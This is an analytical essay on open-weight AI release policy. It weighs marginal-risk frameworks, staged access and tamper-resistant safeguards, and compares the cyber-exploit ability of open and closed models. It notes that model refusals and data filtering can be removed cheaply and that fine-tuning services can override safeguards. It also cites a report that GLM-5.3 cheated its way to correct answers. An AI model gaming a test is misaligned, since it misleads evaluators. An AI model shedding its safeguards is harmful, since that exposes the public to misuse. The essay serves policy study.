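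The victim of an attack usually can't tell either, because a phishing email or a piece of malware rarely shows which model helped write it, or whether one did. If investigators could trace one in a hundred attacks that used an open-weight model, there would be about a 90% chance that they had traced none of the first ten. A lack of reports is therefore to be expected whether misuse is rare or fairly common.

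The same gap makes it hard to claim with confidence that misuse is widespread, because thousands of modified models and millions of downloads are consistent with mostly harmless use. More is known about image abuse partly because the images circulate, so organisations such as the IWF can find and count them. Outsiders can't count conversations about explosives that take place on someone's own computer unless the police seize the machine.

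## When are the available safeguards enough to publish the weights?

Nobody can count private misuse, so developers decide on each release without knowing how much harm earlier ones did. Most people in this debate accept that published weights can't be recalled and that a skilled person can remove a model's refusals. They disagree mainly about who has to prove what. Some would publish unless there is evidence that a release adds serious risk. Others would widen access in steps as the evidence allows, or hold back the most dangerous models until their safeguards can survive tampering.

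### Publishing unless a release adds risk

The argument from marginal risk owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They object that misuse studies often describe what an open model can do without asking what people could already do. Their framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
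3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could strengthen its defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven earlier studies they checked had an incomplete analysis by this standard.

The framework can count against open models as well as for them. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people, because anyone can use a model that someone else has fine-tuned on a particular person. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low because attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use AI too, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. They also cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed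 for a biological attack.

They also write that theirs is "not a complete framework for making release decisions", since it can't weigh benefits against risks. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of July 24 signed by more than 200 organisations, comes closer to a rule. It warns governments against "premature restrictions" and asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see.

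Three days later, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Its main example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to examine more than 17,000 of its attacker's actions after closed models refused to help. The alliance accepts that people can strip an open model's safeguards, but replies that closed weights don't stop determined attackers either. It recommends combining openness with testing, rules against misuse and fast repairs.

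Verified defenders could get special access to closed models instead, but only while the provider and its government allow it. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens one day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A foreign hospital or bank that had planned its defences around those models would have had good reason to want weights of its own.

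Many supporters also have money at stake. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, and other signatories host the models or build products on them. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they mostly offer closed models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign.

### When small risks add up

A rule based on marginal risk can allow every release in a series while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose developers may publish any model that is no more than 5% riskier than the riskiest open model already available, and each new model is 4% riskier than the last. The table starts from a risk of 100. In the last column, better defences also cut the risk by 3% between releases.

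| Releases | Result of each comparison | Total risk, defences unchanged | Total risk, defences improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | Pass | 127 | 105 |
| 12 | Pass | 160 | 111 |
| 18 | Pass | 203 | 117 |
| 24 | Pass | 256 | 123 |

If society could tolerate a risk of 150 and defences did not improve, the eleventh release would exceed that limit even though it passed the same test as the first ten. These numbers are invented, but Tse and colleagues take the general problem seriously and credit the second International AI Safety Report with raising it. DeepSeek's lowest tier has the same weakness because it compares a new model with the strongest open one.

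One reply is to keep the baseline fixed, for example by comparing every new model with those available in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits this because it lets analysts choose other baselines, including hypothetical ones. A fixed baseline shows the growth in risk, but the developer of the eleventh model can prevent only a small part of that growth. Releasing the model raises the risk from 148 to 154, and withholding it would still leave the risk at 148. A cap on total risk therefore makes more sense as a rule for a government or a whole industry than for one company.

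A better reply is that defences improve as well. The last column shows how much this can help, and that defences have to keep pace with the models. If defences cut the risk by about 4% between releases, the total would stay flat.

Real models don't always improve in small steps. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% in government tests in July 2026, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 a month later. The testing conditions may have differed, but a jump that large should fail a strict marginal-risk test. Such a test is weakest when capabilities grow slowly, but it could have stopped the release of GLM-5.3 if Z.ai had applied it.

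### Widening access as the evidence allows

Thinking Machines rejects releasing weights "indiscriminately" but treats openness as the goal. At each step, it wants developers to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It used a marginal-risk comparison to justify publishing Inkling, though it calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". A model no more capable than its rivals could still make harm easier, for instance by being simpler to customise.

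The company's main argument is that defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, while every extension of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. Its answer is to give each group the access it needs for its work:

- Defenders get to use the hosted model early, so they can find and fix flaws.
- Vetted defenders can then fine-tune it, as the winning team in a US government cybersecurity contest did with another model to find and repair vulnerabilities.
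- Vetted safety researchers can study the weights and internal activations.
- The public gets monitored access, which lets the developer see how people try to misuse the model before the controls come off.

Hosted fine-tuning is a middle option because customers can adapt a model while the provider can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend hosted fine-tuning. A staged release doesn't have to end in publishing the weights, but a model that is too risky today may become safe to publish once defences improve.

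The plan has no rule for moving between stages. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify the next step, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those answers, a company under pressure to release could probably find some evidence to support doing so.

Tse and colleagues argue that danger thresholds should be lower for open models. Suppose a provider's filters and bans stop nine in ten attempts at misuse. If the same people made the same attempts with an equally capable open model, ten times as many would go ahead. Publishing the weights also gives all users access at once, so the developer can't admit a university while excluding a criminal group.

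How much lower the threshold should be for an open model depends on how good the closed model's controls are. Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. They also think thresholds for open models could rise over time if users of those models become good at finding and reporting threats. But they give no figure for how much lower the threshold should start.

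### Withholding models until safeguards last

Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer. They would open models "only when there is credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", and restrict or withhold those that pose a credible threat. They argue that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, since models' abilities are growing quickly and nobody can reverse a release. A developer that waits for clear evidence of harm will get it after the weights have spread.

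They don't explicitly require a safeguard to survive tampering, but their reasoning implies it, since a safeguard that someone can remove in an afternoon doesn't mitigate much once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues write more directly that the remaining risk of an open model depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line. This is notable because Z.ai, a leading publisher of open weights, is one of the framework's two authors.

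In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, chief executive Dario Amodei calls for mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He says the company has never advocated banning open weights, though people often confuse his position with a ban, and he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Whether an open model is too risky, and whether safeguards can fix that, would "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He doesn't say what test result should stop a release.

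A strictly applied requirement for durable safeguards would now block every open model above the threshold. Even data filtering, one of the most durable safeguards, could be undone with about $100 of computation or less in the models tested so far, given the right data. The requirement's effect therefore depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. A high threshold would affect a few models a year, while a low one would stop most useful open releases.

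### If a rival publishes anyway

Withholding a model achieves less if another company soon publishes one just as capable. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, it would have kept that level of ability from the public for about six weeks, until the weights of Kimi K3 came out. The delay might have been about ten weeks for GLM-5.3, until Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

These delays are short but still useful, since even six weeks is three times Z.ai's actual delay for GLM-5.3. The calculation also treats the rival's decision as fixed. Moonshot could have justified releasing Kimi K3 by pointing to GLM-5.2, just as Z.ai could point to Moonshot, and if every developer reasons this way, none of them will ever withhold weights.

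The usual solution is a rule that binds everyone. Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, which means including the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. It looks harder for hacking, because governments also want that capability for themselves.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers. He expects open models to help attackers find unknown flaws and run long romance and investment scams with little human supervision. If he is right, the models that matter most for the next wave of attacks are already on people's computers, and withholding the next model won't remove them.

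### How fast cyber ability spreads

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 are the best evidence on how long closed models can stay ahead of open-weight ones in advanced hacking. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits entirely by itself. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 56, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance.

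Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Anyone could then download a skill that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. In July, AISI had warned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's sudden jump in ability. On this test, GLM-5.3 matched it near the short end of that range.

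The ability may also get cheaper as it spreads. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so real costs may vary. The difference was much greater between Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28. AISI has not published a similar comparison for GLM-5.3.

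Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its finding that GLM-5.3 lacks "meaningful safeguards" also helps Anthropic promote its own models. Its finding about the model's cyber ability has some outside support. The US government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September assessment. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular also found that the model could carry out multistage attacks. The finding about safeguards rests on Anthropic's tests alone, but it matters less for an open model because an attacker can remove the model's refusals.

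Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they acknowledge that it can also help defenders. Its marginal risk depends on what people could already download. Kimi K3 had been public for about a month, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution on the target in the government tests. GLM-5.3 therefore probably did add some capability, though testing both models on the same flaws would provide stronger evidence.

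Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied on October 6 that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Interconnects had signed the July letter, so he is not neutral either. His observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is much weaker evidence about long-term risk, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used and a month is a short time to plan and carry out a major attack.

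### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Wide access to a dangerous skill may still reduce harm if defenders benefit from it more than attackers do. Defenders have some advantages in software. Companies can examine their own code and monitor their own systems, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Z.ai uses this argument for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers of a few closed providers.

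Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers also benefit from slow repairs, because a known flaw, like the browser flaws used in Anthropic's tests, is still dangerous on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix. Thinking Machines worries that capable models could speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found low cyber risk, but they explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that defenders would invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. The first assumption still seems to hold for companies with access to the strongest closed models. The last is much less certain now that a downloadable model can build its own exploits.

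Defence looks harder in biology than in software, where a company can patch its servers. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He expects this but has not measured it, and he says that testing should settle the question.

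The balance between attackers and defenders therefore differs by field, and so does the usefulness of the safeguards. Data filtering, the most durable safeguard, works better for specialised biology, where attackers may have the greater advantage, than for hacking. In cybersecurity, a developer has to rely much more on defenders fixing vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them.

### What would change people's minds

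The most useful evidence would come from measuring how much a model helps people who want to cause harm. Researchers could ask three similar groups to carry out a safe stand-in for part of an attack. One group would use the new model with its refusals removed, another the best existing open model, and the third only the internet. If the first group did no better than the second, the case for withholding the new model would be weak. If it did much better, the trial would provide the evidence of marginal risk that supporters of publication ask for. No company in the Future of Life Institute's index has disclosed such a trial of its current flagship model.

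For cybersecurity, the speed of defence matters as much. If hospitals, banks and software makers could take four months or less to find and fix most of the flaws that a new closed model reveals, attackers using an open model of similar skill would have few easy targets. If repairs typically take a year, defenders are still exposed when the weights come out, and each further release adds to the backlog. For the flaws that defenders found with early access to Mythos Preview, the share with repairs installed before late August is more informative than the total number.

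The cost of undoing a safeguard matters only if attackers have no easier route. A filter that took $1 million to reverse would add little protection if an equally capable model without the filter were already on Hugging Face. It could add much more protection if the model were more capable than all other open models in a dangerous field. The developer would then need to compare the cost with the budget of the richest group likely to publish a modified copy, because everyone else could use that copy for free.
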